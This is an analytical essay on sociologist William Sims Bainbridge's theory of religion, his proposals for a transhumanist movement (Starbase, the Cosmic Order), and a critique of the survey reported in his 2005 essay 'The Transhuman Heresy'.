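# William Sims Bainbridge on Transhumanism as a Social Movement and "The Transhuman Heresy"

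## Bainbridge's theory of religion and of social movements

William Sims Bainbridge is an American sociologist best known for his work on new religions. He earned his doctorate at Harvard in 1975 with a dissertation on the origins of space travel, which he published the next year as *The Spaceflight Revolution*. He based *Satan's Power* (1978) on several years as a participant observer in the Process Church, a small religious group whose founders had been Scientologists. He later studied the Children of God, a religious group also known as the Family International, and published *The Endtime Family* in 2002. Between these two studies, he and Rodney Stark, a colleague at the University of Washington, developed a general theory of religion in a series of articles and two books, *The Future of Religion* (1985) and *A Theory of Religion* (1987).

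In 1992 Bainbridge moved to the National Science Foundation, the US government agency that funds basic research, where he first ran the sociology programme and later worked on computing. He and Mihail Roco, a nanotechnology specialist at the Foundation, edited reports on "converging technologies", the idea that nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science were merging and that the combination could improve human abilities. *The Transhuman Heresy* (2005) cites three such volumes, two of which Bainbridge had edited, to support its claim that the remaking of human nature "may soon become possible".

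Transhumanism is the view that people should be free to use technology to go beyond the present limits of human bodies, minds and lifespans, and the name also refers to the movement of people who hold that view. The biologist Julian Huxley used the word in 1957, but the modern movement grew up around magazines, conferences and email lists in the late 1980s and the 1990s. In 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association to bring together transhumanists of any politics and to make the subject more respectable in universities. The association was loosely organised until about 2001, when the sociologist James Hughes became its secretary. It then adopted a constitution and incorporated as a non-profit. By 2005 it had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries, a yearly conference called TransVision, and almost no paid staff. Some members hoped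 for longer lives and sharper minds through medicine. Others went further and hoped to use cryonics (freezing a person at death so that later medicine might revive and cure them) or to copy a mind into a computer.

### Rewards and what stands in for them

In *A Theory of Religion*, Stark and Bainbridge wanted to build a theory that worked like geometry, deriving 344 propositions from seven axioms. They meant the propositions to be tested by observation. The axioms concern how people act, perceive and prefer, and none concerns religion, as the Equinox Religion Library's *Stausberg/Theories, 9. Stark and Bainbridge* points out. Religion enters "through the backdoor", as what people turn to when they fail to get what they want. Stark and Bainbridge called the theory reductionist and did not mean it as a confession.

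The theory begins with the premise that people seek rewards and try to avoid costs. Durk Hak's *Compensators (General And Specific Compensators)* defines a reward as anything a person desires, material or not, so both a meal and respect count. To get rewards, people look for explanations, meaning instructions good enough to act on. When nobody has such instructions, they look for an exchange partner who can supply the reward in return for something else.

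Some rewards are scarce, and a few cannot be supplied by anyone. For these cases Stark and Bainbridge introduced the compensator, a promise of a reward that nobody can obtain or check now. André Nauta, in the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society's *Stark, Rodney*, identifies a major proposition: people who cannot get a reward will accept a compensator instead and treat it as if it were the reward. Hak, in the same encyclopedia's *Rational Choice Theory*, likens compensators to IOUs. The comparison is good because people will work for an IOU today, and the debt may turn out to be sound. A compensator may also turn out to be true, since the definition requires only that it cannot be checked now.

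A specific compensator promises one limited thing, such as the cure of one illness, while a general compensator promises a great range of rewards or a reward of vast scope. Magic offers specific compensators and religion offers general ones. Magic's promises are therefore easier to test, because people can see when a charm against fever has failed but cannot check whether the dead have reached heaven. No human can credibly offer a reward as large as eternal life, so the offer has to come from a supernatural partner.

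Bainbridge's own example is the wish not to die. A farmer in an early village who has this wish might try every remedy she knows, then ask other people, and find that none of them has one either. But neighbours trade news as well as grain, including rumours about where such a remedy might be found. Bainbridge supposes that, over many retellings, the rumours grow into the idea of a supernatural realm whose inhabitants might be willing to help. The farmer can now offer these new exchange partners rites, gifts and obedience. In return she receives a promise of life after death, which she cannot test until she has completed her side of the exchange.

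Bainbridge also calls magic and religion "pseudosolutions" for people who were "obligated but unable to offer real solutions". For example, a son who cannot cure his dying mother can tell her that she will live again. Bainbridge inferred that people with few social obligations are freer to be atheists. *Explaining Atheism* (2010) tested this claim and criticized him for relying on bivariate statistics, which compare two variables at a time and so leave out other factors that might explain the link.

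Some people gain status as intermediaries between farmers and the gods, and become priests. Farming societies and writing bring fixed texts and a professional clergy. Reformers then appear, their followers turn them into messiahs or messengers of God soon after their deaths, and large religious bureaucracies follow. (Bainbridge's list of reformers oddly begins with Osiris, an Egyptian god.) An established religious organisation has what Bainbridge calls a sacred monopoly, an exclusive hold on supernatural promises in its society, and its leaders protect it by suppressing independent magicians. A rival who could actually deliver the promised rewards would threaten them more than any magician, so Bainbridge predicts that churches will try to suppress transhumanism.

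That prediction depends on a condition that was part of the theory from early on. Bainbridge wrote in *Religion for a Galactic Civilization 2.0* that religion will arise in any intelligent species that has a society and strong desires "which the current level of technology cannot satisfy". The level of technology therefore partly determines how much religion there is. If medicine or computing could satisfy the wish not to die, one of the main reasons for accepting the compensator would disappear.

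The village story is a conjecture about history. Bainbridge cites computer simulations of how religious beliefs could emerge among people who deal with one another in pursuit of rewards. Such simulations can show that the steps in the story are consistent with one another, but not that they actually happened.

### What happens when churches weaken

The theory classifies religious groups as churches, sects or cults. A church is a conventional religious organisation. A sect is a deviant organisation with traditional beliefs and practices, and a cult is a deviant organisation with novel ones. "Deviant" means only that the group departs from its society's norms. Believers who leave a denomination because it has grown too comfortable form a sect, and the Process Church was a cult. Many scholars now say "new religious movement" because "cult" is often taken as an insult. The University of Virginia's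 *Cult Group Controversies*, a teaching page that quotes these definitions, defends "cult" as a technical term because the newer phrase does not distinguish sects from cults. According to the Encyclopedia of Religion and Society, Stark and Bainbridge also graded cults by how organised they are. An audience cult has almost no organisation, a client cult has organised providers who serve loosely connected customers, and a cult movement tries to meet all of its members' spiritual needs.

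Bainbridge gives three causes for secularization, the loss of influence by traditional religious organisations. Science has discredited some traditional beliefs, radical politics has offered poor people the triumph on earth that earlier generations looked for in heaven, and people who move leave their childhood congregation without automatically joining another. He thinks people need religion no less than before, because they still die and still want something that nobody around them can supply. When a church accommodates itself to the secular world, some members break away and found a stricter sect. Where churches weaken across a whole region, he argues, cults and occult beliefs take their place, and some of those cults will become respectable denominations.

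Researchers can check part of the claim, that people without a religious affiliation are mostly not atheists. Bainbridge adds that they are more open than other groups to unconventional supernatural beliefs. Stark was still defending the first point years later, when he told Baptist News Global that the growing number of Americans with no religious affiliation were "unchurched" and not irreligious. He may well be right, but that would not show that new religions replace the old ones on anything like the same scale. Bainbridge reports in his own essay that the Swedenborgians, a new religion of the eighteenth century with doctrines about life on other planets, had about 6,500 American members in 1926 and lost 60 percent of them by 1970. In *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited* (2002), he also worried about what would happen to American birth rates if the United States followed other industrial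 nations in "abandoning religion", which is hard to reconcile with the view that only the old denominations are in decline.

The theory suggests an opportunity for transhumanists. A weak church leaves people without a promise about death, and they might consider cryonics or mind copying among the alternatives. But if Bainbridge is right that unaffiliated people lean towards the supernatural, a movement that talks about laboratories may not be what they are looking for.

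### Do people all want the same thing?

Stark and Bainbridge's theory is a rational choice theory, which assumes that people choose what seems to them the most efficient means to their goals. Sociologists have argued over it for decades. *The Stark-Bainbridge Theory of Religion* (1984) found internal difficulties and unwarranted assumptions in it, and held that another theory could account for much of the same evidence. In 1995 the *Journal for the Scientific Study of Religion* devoted a special issue to the dispute. The economist Laurence Iannaccone defended the approach in *Voodoo Economics* (1995), calling many of the criticisms unfounded and arguing that the approach unified a wide range of findings and produced new hypotheses.

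Hak thought that the defenders made the stronger case in that debate, except on the question of preferences. Traditional economics treats a person's preferences as stable, so that choices change only when costs or opportunities change. The critics answered that preferences vary between people and over time, and that social surroundings shape them. Some rational choice theorists were willing to include this in their theory. Others replied that they did not need to, because social and cultural limits are enough to explain people's choices.

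That reply may be enough to explain why someone joins one congregation and not another. It gives much less support to Bainbridge's argument about technology, which requires churchgoers and cryonics customers to want the same reward. If a religious upbringing teaches people to want the company of God, and not to accept a very long life on earth in its place, then cryonics is no substitute for heaven and churches have little to fear from the companies that sell it. The theory takes the desire as given, so finding out which reward believers want requires asking them.

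The word "monopoly" is also a problem. McKinnon (2013), in *A Critique of the "Religious Economy"*, objects that rational choice theorists take the religious market literally and so stop noticing how religion differs from a market. Stark and his later co-author Roger Finke had insisted that their economic language was not "mere metaphor", but a literal reading causes two problems for Bainbridge. First, he expects sacred monopolies to be alert and aggressive towards transhumanists, whereas Stark described the state-supported churches of northern Europe as lazy firms that do nothing to create demand. A lazy monopoly may still use the state to suppress a competitor. Second, it is unclear who the monopolist would be in the United States, which has no established church and many competing ones. Stark used this competition to explain why Americans are so religious.

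### From lone inventors to space agencies

People can share a wish for a longer life without being organised. Bainbridge described how a shared wish becomes a movement using a scale with four levels of social coordination, from his 1985 chapter in Stark's sociology textbook. His example is the history in *The Spaceflight Revolution*.

At the lowest level, parallel behaviour, people do roughly the same thing for similar reasons without directly influencing one another. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky in Russia, Robert Goddard in the United States and Hermann Oberth in his early work each developed the principles of spaceflight independently. Their publications then drew enthusiasts into an informal international network. This was collective behaviour, mass activity with only informal coordination, which sociologists say also includes fads and riots. Collective behaviour becomes a social movement when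 it gains some formal organisation, as spaceflight did when volunteers founded societies in Germany, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The top level is the societal institution. Wernher von Braun in Germany and Sergei Korolev in the Soviet Union took the movement on what Bainbridge calls "a military detour", winning government support for rockets, and it became a set of national space programmes. After that, he says, the early enthusiasm gave way to bureaucracy.

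Bainbridge holds that without the spaceflight movement, modern space rocketry would not have arrived when it did. The first long-range missiles had to be big because early atomic warheads were heavy, and big missiles could also reach orbit. If von Braun's V-2 project had run a little slower, he argues, cruise missiles would have carried the warheads in the 1950s instead. Warheads would have shrunk by the time anyone returned to rockets, and nobody would have built a rocket much larger than the Minuteman, which can put only the lightest satellites into orbit. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke took the book to mean that space travel was a "technological mutation" that should have waited for the twenty-first century.

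Some later historians gave more weight to the German military's needs and the Soviet state's technocratic values. Bainbridge answered that they were looking at later phases and that the movement was "crucial at the very beginning", though he granted that how long its influence lasted was debatable. This concedes a fair amount, since even in his account the armies paid for the rockets, and the enthusiasts mattered because they had a design and a purpose ready at the right moment. The space age happened only once, so there is no second case to compare it with.

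On the same scale, transhumanists had only recently become a social movement when Bainbridge began to write about them. Their email lists of the 1990s were collective behaviour, while the World Transhumanist Association, which had a constitution and officers, was a formal organisation but still very far from an institution. Formal organisation does not guarantee that a movement will achieve much. Americans founded many pro-space groups after the Apollo programme ended, but Bainbridge, citing their historian Michael Michaud, conceded that they had achieved no significant breakthroughs. He thought they were too respectable. In 2002 he concluded that spaceflight could probably never develop fully without "the often irrational impetus that a social movement can contribute", and he began to propose a movement of his own.

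## Bainbridge's plans for a transhumanist movement, 2002 to 2009

### Starbase

Bainbridge made his first proposal in *The Spaceflight Revolution Revisited*, an essay in NASA's *Looking Backward, Looking Forward* (2002), the proceedings of a symposium on forty years of American human spaceflight. He spends much of the essay on the ordinary reasons for going into space and concludes that none would take people much beyond Earth orbit.

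Robot probes and telescopes already do the scientific work in space. Bainbridge thought that if science were the main purpose, NASA could have gone on building the Saturn I, a rocket then forty years old. The Earth has ample supplies of almost every useful element, so nobody would pay to ship ore from Mars. Countries with fast-growing populations cannot afford colonies, and many rich countries have shrinking populations. Few Americans wanted to spend more on the space programme. Their share rose from 7.8 percent in 1973 to 10.8 percent in 1998, and at that pace they would become a majority in about 2325. Bainbridge immediately called this projection "scientifically indefensible", since support went up and down with events and had reached 18.9 percent in 1988. He also expected launches to stay expensive for decades. Reusable rockets have since weakened that argument, although cheaper launches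 do not in themselves give people a reason to live on Mars.

Religion can supply stronger motives, but the space-minded religions Bainbridge knew of discouraged him. Members of Heaven's Gate and the Solar Temple had tried to reach other worlds by killing themselves, and the Solar Temple had also committed murders. The Hare Krishna movement had published a book recommending chanting as the way to visit other planets. He concluded that such groups would probably rely on rituals rather than rockets, and he suggested "a totally new kind of movement" that would use technology to meet needs once met by religion and politics.

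Bainbridge proposed building the movement around Starbase, a database of recorded personalities that would eventually travel to the stars. People could begin making low-fidelity recordings of themselves at once. Later advances in neuroscience, genetics, computing and robotics would allow others to revive them in bodies suited to other worlds, whether biological, robotic or a mixture. The first crews would travel as stored personalities, and later colonists would follow as radio signals. Space colonies pay no return to the people who invest in them, so his plan would give investors another life instead.

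He attached two conditions to the offer. The first was that nobody could be revived on Earth, because a planet where no one died would soon have no room for children. Bainbridge wanted a worldwide constitutional law against revival on Earth and saw the campaign against human cloning as its beginning. He expected later bans on Earth to cover other technologies, including "advanced forms of artificial intelligence" and humanlike robots, so scientists might have to do such work on the Moon or Mars. No worldwide ban on advanced AI had come into force by late 2026.

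The other condition was that people must earn their new lives by helping to explore and settle space. Bainbridge derived this from geometry. If settled worlds fill a sphere, their number grows with the cube of its radius, while the surface from which ships can reach new solar systems grows only with the square. A sphere ten times as wide holds a thousand times as many people but has only a hundred times as much frontier. As the sphere expands, there are fewer new worlds per person, so there might not be room for endless copies of everybody.

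Each generation would revive the contributors who came before it and trust the next generation to do the same. Bainbridge argued that future generations must keep this promise if they hope to be revived themselves. But a generation could revive its own parents, ignore people who had died a thousand years earlier, and still expect its children to look after it. A state pension works in a similar way and has the same weakness. In the terms of Bainbridge's own theory, Starbase offers a compensator in return for work today. It differs from a church's promise in that the exchange partner is posterity rather than a god.

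Bainbridge also worried in the essay that educated populations were having few children while "uneducated populations and fundamentalist groups" grew. He proposed interstellar immortality as a way for well-educated people to increase their numbers, and thought that those who made extraordinary contributions might earn the right to live several lives at once in different solar systems.

### Forty thousand questions

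Bainbridge had already begun to record himself. He called the method personality capture, which meant recording someone's memories, opinions and traits in enough detail for a computer to imitate or revive the person. In May 1997 he started a website, The Question Factory, to collect material for questionnaires about aspects of personality that standard psychological tests missed. The first result was eight programs with 15,600 items. By 2003 he had used the open-ended answers of tens of thousands of people to write 40,000 items. He had answered all of them himself, placed 1,000 copies of his data in archives, and was preparing to answer another 40,000 about events that aroused twenty different emotions in him.

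Bainbridge later added a different kind of record, his play in virtual worlds. By 2009 he had spent 2,400 hours in the online game World of Warcraft and about 1,500 in other virtual worlds. He thought it plausible that software could learn from such play to run a person's character after the person logged off.

These projects show that Bainbridge was serious, since few people would answer 40,000 questions about themselves to illustrate a theory, but they don't show that the method captures a person. A questionnaire records what people report about themselves, and most memories never come up in one. To test the method, someone would have to build a simulation from the answers and check whether it could predict what he said or did in situations the questions had not covered.

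### The Yale address

On 25 June 2003 Bainbridge spoke to transhumanists at an award dinner at Yale University. The address, published as *Challenge and Response* (2003), is angrier than the essay for NASA. He now thought that science as a whole might be stagnating. In 1972 he had watched from a Florida beach as the last mission to the Moon launched. As a student at Yale he had heard a lecturer predict a breakthrough in nuclear fusion within five years, but forty-four years later it had not come. He also said that sociology had made no progress since he earned his doctorate.

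Bainbridge's figures on lifespan are weaker evidence than they look. Life expectancy for white American men rose from 48 years for those born in 1900 to 74 for those born in 2000. Bainbridge projected this forward "at the same rate of increase" to 114 years for men born in 2100, and contrasted the result with a Census Bureau projection of about 88. He reached 114 by multiplying 74 by the same factor, roughly 1.54, whereas adding another 26 years would have given 100. He also reported the Bureau's reason for its lower figure: most of the earlier gain had come from preventing the deaths of infants and young adults, and that gain could not be repeated. Lifespans could therefore grow more slowly even if medical research were going well.

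Bainbridge proposed six ways to innovate inside existing institutions. Researchers could take on demanding new applications, such as enhancing human mental abilities. Their funders could pay for more fundamental science. Disciplines could converge, a change he and Roco were already promoting. Scientists could attempt projects that might well fail, as he had done with personality capture. They could also question traditional assumptions and bring new kinds of people into decisions, where he expected hostility. His example of questioning an assumption was a project to upload personalities to a computer. He predicted that religions would balk at it because they are "in the death business".

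For larger-scale work, Bainbridge borrowed the sociologist Herbert Blumer's idea of a general movement, a broad change in consciousness carried by many groups and overlapping networks, with no single organisation in charge. Some parts of the transhumanist movement would thrive inside government agencies and corporations. Others would be private scientific or educational organisations, experimental communities, or individuals working alone. Bainbridge thought that movements entirely outside powerful institutions seldom succeed. His own position at the National Science Foundation fits this plan well.

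Bainbridge did not expect the open phase to last. He thought progress might remain possible in public for "perhaps a decade or a century", but that "sooner rather than later" his listeners would also have to build a network of clandestine groups that could survive the downfall of the surrounding society. He gave three possible causes of rebellion. First, powerful institutions might withhold vital information, so that people would have to distribute government and industrial secrets themselves, a surprising suggestion from a federal official. Second, scientists might need to carry out research that the authorities had needlessly prohibited, and his current examples were psychedelics, human cloning and some parts of cryptography. Third, overt repression might drive people into a scientific counterculture. He conceded that information of interest to transhumanists was not greatly restricted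 at the time.

Bainbridge named religion as an opponent but gave more time to the others. He said that aerospace companies are in business to sell expensive equipment, and that drug companies are in business to sell costly treatments and are "not in the business of ending disease altogether". He expected elites to fight because transcendence would destroy the social structures that keep them in place, and the public to resist losing its illusions. He ended with President Eisenhower's 1961 warnings about the military-industrial complex and a "scientific-technological elite".

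Bainbridge reasons that drug companies, like churches, depend on an unsolved problem and so will resist its solution. The argument is incomplete for medicine, because a company with a cure can charge a great deal for it and take customers from rivals who sell only treatments. He also lists so many enemies of transhumanism that his prediction about churches becomes harder to test. If governments ban cloning, or if nobody funds research on uploading, the cause could be religious pressure, but by his own account it could equally be corporate interest, official caution or public distaste.

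Bainbridge called AI necessary "if humanity is ever to transcend the limitations of our current existence", but said that none of its promises had been fulfilled. Computers could not converse in natural English or write a president's speeches from polling data, as enthusiasts had predicted in the 1960s. He blamed short-term funding from military and security agencies, which wanted surveillance. His assessment is now out of date, since AI systems converse fluently, draft speeches and carry out long technical tasks. Commercial laboratories built the strongest of these systems. His assessment is also hard to reconcile with his essay for NASA, where he had claimed that AI and computer graphics "could even today" produce a realistic simulation of a person from a full enough record, because such a simulation would need to hold a conversation.

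### A visitor at the seminar

In *Humanity 2.0*, from the same year, the bioethicist Carl Elliott gave an outsider's account of the movement. He described an introductory seminar held at Yale, in the basement of a college dormitory, as part of TransVision 2003, a conference that the World Transhumanist Association co-sponsored. One speaker at the seminar talked of lifespans of 7,000 years and advised people over 40 to look into cryonics. Elliott did not attend the main conference, and he does not mention Bainbridge.

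Elliott noticed religious overtones in transhumanism. Transhumanists had something like sacred texts, including Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation*, on building things atom by atom, and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, on moving minds into computers. They had beliefs about resurrection, a word for unbelievers ("bio-Luddites"), and an expected end-time in the Singularity, when machines more intelligent than people would change the world beyond recognition. They urged one another to "spread our memes". They resented the comparison with religion. James Hughes, the association's secretary, replied that transhumanists dealt with one another mainly online, so their social ties were much weaker than those of church members. Elliott accepted the point and thought most people at the seminar were no more like cult members than the average Amway representative.

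The reply matters more for Bainbridge's plans than for Elliott's article. Elliott compared beliefs, and people can believe in resurrection without knowing one another. A movement that asks its members to work for centuries, or to form secret groups, needs people who trust one another and would notice if someone left. On Stark and Bainbridge's scale of cults, the transhumanists of 2003 mostly resembled an audience, with cryonics companies serving a small number of clients. They were far from being a group that meets all its members' spiritual needs.

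### The Cosmic Order

Bainbridge tried to describe a group of that kind in *Religion for a Galactic Civilization 2.0* (2009). In the first version, published in 1982, before either of his theoretical books with Stark, he had called for "a Church of God Galactic". The Italian transhumanist Giulio Prisco named a 2007 post, *Religions for a Galactic Civilization*, after the original. He found the original dated and promised to ask Bainbridge how he would write it now. In the new version, the church became the Cosmic Order, "a very demanding social movement" that would require extreme discipline.

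Bainbridge's case for the Order rests partly on the question of why aliens have not already settled the Earth. If colony ships travel at a thousandth of the speed of light between worlds 25 light years apart, and each colony needs a thousand years to develop before it can send out its own ships, then each step takes 26,000 years. Crossing a galaxy about 100,000 light years wide takes 4,000 steps, or roughly a hundred million years, which is a small fraction of the galaxy's age. Something must therefore stop most civilizations from spreading, and Bainbridge suggests that the cause is social. Aggressive societies destroy themselves, with nuclear weapons or otherwise, while safe ones suppress the urges that might have sent them to the stars. A species has only a few decades between discovering nuclear physics and meeting one of these fates, and only a movement with a transcendent goal could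 act that quickly.

The arithmetic is sound, but the conclusion is a guess. Bainbridge himself mentions other explanations, such as that humans may have arisen early. The lack of evidence for other civilizations doesn't establish which obstacle stopped them, or whether they existed at all.

He also argues that people will have religion "whether we want it or not", so their religions should favour science and space travel. He calls for "several really aggressive, attractive space religions" to meet the emotional needs of different groups and drive "traditional religions and retrograde cults from the field". He recommends science fiction as the best source of doctrine. Science fiction is full of grand visions of the galaxy and, he says, of "occult and pseudoscientific ideas" that might serve people's religious needs "if packaged in new churches". He does not explain why believers who joined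 for the pseudoscience would support the science, though this problem with space cults had discouraged him in 2002.

What the Cosmic Order would offer is essentially Starbase again, now as a process in four stages:

1. Specialists record a person's memories, personality, skills, body and genes.
2. They put the record into a vast database, where later generations can draw on the person's experience.
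3. A robot spacecraft or a radio signal carries the data to a new colony around another star.
4. The colony reconstitutes the person in a young body.

Bainbridge describes the recording stage in most detail. It would include a DNA sample, questionnaires, tests of skill and memory, and measurements of the person's relations with others. Instruments would monitor the person's response to "carefully-designed intense challenges". The person would also write an autobiography with the help of trained interviewers, and perhaps write a novel about the life they hoped to lead on the new world. People could ask for improvements, though Bainbridge warns that someone edited too heavily would no longer be the same person. During each new life the person could be recorded again, and the colony could send the longer record to another world.

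Whether this counts as survival depends on what a person is. Bainbridge holds that a person is a pattern of relationships and forces that persists while the body's matter changes, and he is willing to call it the soul. If he is right, a good enough copy is the original person. But he also allows some people to live several lives at once. Two copies that wake on different planets will have different experiences from the first morning, and neither will feel what happens to the other. We would naturally call them two people who share a past. In that case, a single copy made after death may also be a new person who remembers the old one. If so, someone who joined the Order to avoid dying would not have received what they were promised.

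Bainbridge also had to find members. In a 2011 conference paper reported by Cimino (2011) in *Transhumanism*, the anthropologist Abou Farman cited surveys in which atheists and agnostics made up 72 to 85 percent of members of transhumanist and similar groups. These figures suggest that the people most interested in uploading are among the least likely to join a church, although some atheists may want a community with rituals.

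### The Order of Cosmic Engineers

By 2009 Bainbridge and other transhumanists had already tried something similar with the Order of Cosmic Engineers. The order held its first large meeting on 14 June 2008 in Silvermoon, a city in World of Warcraft, according to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*. Prisco later named Bainbridge, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt among its founding "Architects" in *Virtually Sacred, by Robert Geraci*, a post on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a transhumanist think tank.

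Philippe Van Nedervelde, a founder of the Order, presented it at a workshop in the virtual world Second Life in *Awaken the Universe* (2008). He read out a prospectus that began with building a community, moved on to uploading minds, and ended with engineering new universes, and added, "There is no tongue-in-cheek here whatsoever." His account gives a good idea of the group's aims but no evidence that Bainbridge had a leading role. It mentions him only in a note, as an editor of a book on converging technologies.

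Van Nedervelde called the Order an "unreligion". He thought science had freed people from false beliefs but left them without a warm community, and he wanted to keep what he called the "huggability" of religious groups while dropping faith. Five years earlier, Hughes had cited the same lack of close ties as a defence. The Order's remedy was to hold more meetings online.

In January 2009 the Order issued a statement defending the movement's radical side against pressure to play it down, as IEET's *Cosmic Engineers Defend Transhumanism's Radicalism* (2009) reported. The Order then stalled. Prisco said this was because the founders never reached a real consensus on the core ideas, and he concluded that a committee cannot design such a thing quickly. His next project, the Turing Church, effectively succeeded the Order in 2010.

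This only partly tests Bainbridge's proposal, because he had wanted a religion and the Order refused to ask for faith. It does count against his suggestion that people could put a new faith together from available parts, since the founders agreed on far more than most strangers do and still could not settle on a shared vision.

### Studying a movement and wanting it to win

Bainbridge openly supported transhumanism. In 2002 he wrote, "Count me among the optimists," and Cimino's report introduces him as a "pioneer in this movement" as well as a prominent sociologist. His support raises the question of whether his findings are less reliable.

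There is a good case for Bainbridge's involvement in the movement he studied. He knew transhumanists as colleagues, so he could learn things that a visitor had to ask about. Elliott wondered throughout the seminar whether transhumanists really believed in uploading and robot bodies, and weeks later he was still asking Hughes by email how plausible these technologies were. Hughes answered that members thought them "quite real" but differed widely on when they would arrive. Designing a movement also forced Bainbridge to be specific about who would pay, who would be revived and why anyone would keep the promise to revive them, and critics can examine his answers. Many scholars of the labour and civil rights movements have wanted those movements to succeed, and readers do not reject their work for that reason.

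Some of Bainbridge's predictions are also recruiting arguments. In the 2009 essay he warns that "mobs of outraged opponents" will try to destroy the archives, and that people will be strong enough to survive their enemies only if they join a transcendental movement. Whether or not it is accurate, a forecast of persecution gives people a reason to join and stay. It also lets members blame outsiders if the movement fails to grow. Bainbridge's own evidence suggests the simpler explanation that few people want what the movement offers.

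Bainbridge could also help bring about what he predicts. By announcing that religions are in the death business and that new faiths should drive them out, he is likely to provoke objections from some clergy. Those objections would seem to confirm his theory, but a church with no monopoly to protect might object too.

Bainbridge is a well-placed witness to what transhumanists hope for and how they organise, but he has a stake in his predictions about what their opponents will do. This does not show that he is wrong about the churches. It does mean that readers need evidence that does not depend on his judgment, such as what churches have done or how religious people answer questions about technology.

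## "The Transhuman Heresy": the argument and the survey

By 2005 Bainbridge had begun to ask religious people what they thought of transhumanist technologies. He published their answers in *The Transhuman Heresy*, together with the argument he wanted to test. The *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a transhumanist journal, published the essay in a special issue on religion.

### The argument

Bainbridge applies his theory of religion to transhumanism. He argues that technology may soon supply some of the rewards that churches can only promise, so churches will resist it for the same reason they suppress magic. He concludes that all but the most secularized religions will call transhumanism sacrilegious and try to suppress it.

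The step from magic to technology is the weakest in the argument. People have long prayed for healing, and medicine now does much of what they prayed for, yet churches have founded hospitals and still run many of them. Bainbridge could reply that medicine only postpones death, so a church loses nothing important by running a hospital. That reply seems fair, but it narrows the prediction. Churches should then object most to technologies that promise to end death, and hardly at all to those that look like better medicine.

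Bainbridge also exempts the most secularized religions without giving a way to identify them in advance. If a church welcomed human enhancement, he could say it must already have been secularized. In a fair test, researchers would first sort the churches, perhaps by how literally their members take the Bible, and only then ask the members about technology.

### Seven stories

Bainbridge handed out his questionnaire at TransVision 2003, and then through classes at religious colleges and a secular university. It opened with seven vignettes, short stories in which he randomly varied three details to see whether they changed people's judgments. Each detail had two forms, so each story had eight versions. Each of the 435 respondents read one version of every story and judged whether the character's plan was good or bad. In one version of the first story, Michael, a senior medical researcher with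 an incurable disease, decides to enter cryonic suspension so that future doctors can cure him. In another, Mary, a healthy high school teacher, does the same because she wants to see the future.

Some of the plans in the stories were Bainbridge's own. Elizabeth, in the fourth story, has answered 40,000 questions and hopes that computers will let her ideas influence people after her death. Carl, an airline electrician in the seventh, volunteers to have his personality and genetic code sent to a distant planet, where he will begin a new life. Albert, a brain surgeon in the third, goes further and plans to have his mind scanned into a computer by a process that will destroy his brain.

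The character's sex and expertise made almost no difference. Across the seven stories, 31 percent approved when the character was a man and 33 percent when it was a woman. The figures for experts and non-experts were also 31 and 33. Bainbridge gives no figures for the third detail, which was often the character's motive. Those figures could have shown whether believers make an exception for someone who is dying.

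He then compared respondents by their belief in God, using a standard question with six answers. About 56 percent said they knew God existed and had no doubts. He put everyone else, from atheists to people who believed with some doubts, into a single group. The table shows how many in each group thought each plan was good.

| Plan | No doubt that God exists | Some doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cryonic suspension | 13% | 28% |
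| Recording all one's experiences | 77% | 81% |
| Scanning one's mind into a computer | 10% | 28% |
| Uploading a personality from questionnaires | 22% | 34% |
| Cloning oneself | 5% | 19% |
| Tiny robots that clean the blood vessels | 46% | 57% |
| Sending a personality to a distant planet | 11% | 27% |
| Average of the seven | 26% | 39% |

Bainbridge thought the story about recording one's experiences was too bland to divide people. Without it, average approval falls to about 18 percent among firm believers and 32 percent among the rest.

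The doubters were hardly enthusiastic, though. The recordings and the robots were the only ideas that a majority of them approved of. Nearly three quarters did not think cryonics or interstellar resurrection was a good plan, and loyalty to a church can't explain most of those answers.

The questionnaire also asked people whether they agreed with various statements. The widest gap on these statements was over cloning, with 81 percent of firm believers wanting a law against cloning human beings, compared with 38 percent of the others. The gap was much smaller on whether cryonics would enable people to survive otherwise fatal accidents and illnesses, with 17 percent of firm believers agreeing, compared with 31 percent of the others.

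This fits the theory poorly. The robots, the most medical of the disputed technologies, got the most support from believers, as the narrower prediction requires. But cloning produces a baby with the donor's genes, and the donor still dies, so it is a poor substitute for heaven. If believers were mainly defending the promise of eternal life, cryonics and mind scanning should have divided people more than cloning did.

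### An impossible percentage

Bainbridge also asked how much confidence people had in those who run organised religion and the scientific community. Average approval of the seven plans was 26 percent among people with a great deal of confidence in organised religion and 38 percent among those with hardly any. Approval rose with confidence in the scientific community, from 25 percent among people with hardly any to 34 percent among those with only some and 42 percent among those with a great deal.

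One of the figures behind these averages must be wrong. According to the published table, 52 percent of people with "only some" confidence in science approved of sending a personality to a distant planet. That group made up 52 percent of the sample, so its approvals alone would come to 27 percent of all respondents (0.52 × 0.52). But the figures for believers and doubters imply that only 18 percent of all respondents approved:

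0.562 × 11 + 0.438 × 27 ≈ 18

The other published figures suggest that the right number is about 13 percent approval among people with only some confidence in science. People with a great deal of confidence were 30 percent of the sample and 30 percent of them approved, which accounts for 9 of the 18 percentage points of overall approval. People with hardly any confidence were 14 percent of the sample and 12 percent of them approved, which accounts for 1.7 points. Another 4 percent gave no answer about science, and if they approved at the average rate, they account for 0.7 points. That leaves 6.6 points for the 52 percent with only some confidence.

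Replacing 52 with 13 lowers this group's average from 34 percent to about 29. The printed average includes the 52, so the error was already there when Bainbridge calculated the average. He may have copied the group's share of the sample into the wrong cell. The correction doesn't change his conclusion, because approval still rises with confidence in science, from 25 to 29 to 42 percent.

### Who answered

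Bainbridge acknowledged that he sought people with strong views because they were likely to expose faults in the questions. He recruited transhumanists and deliberately included many religious conservatives. That made sense for testing a questionnaire, but the sample can't reliably show how far apart believers and doubters are, since many of the doubters were recruited because they already liked the technologies.

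Hughes (2007), in *The Compatibility of Religious and Transhumanist Views of Metaphysics*, says the sample included about a hundred transhumanists. Most of them were probably doubters. In surveys of the World Transhumanist Association in 2004 and 2005, only 24 percent of members called themselves religious or spiritual.

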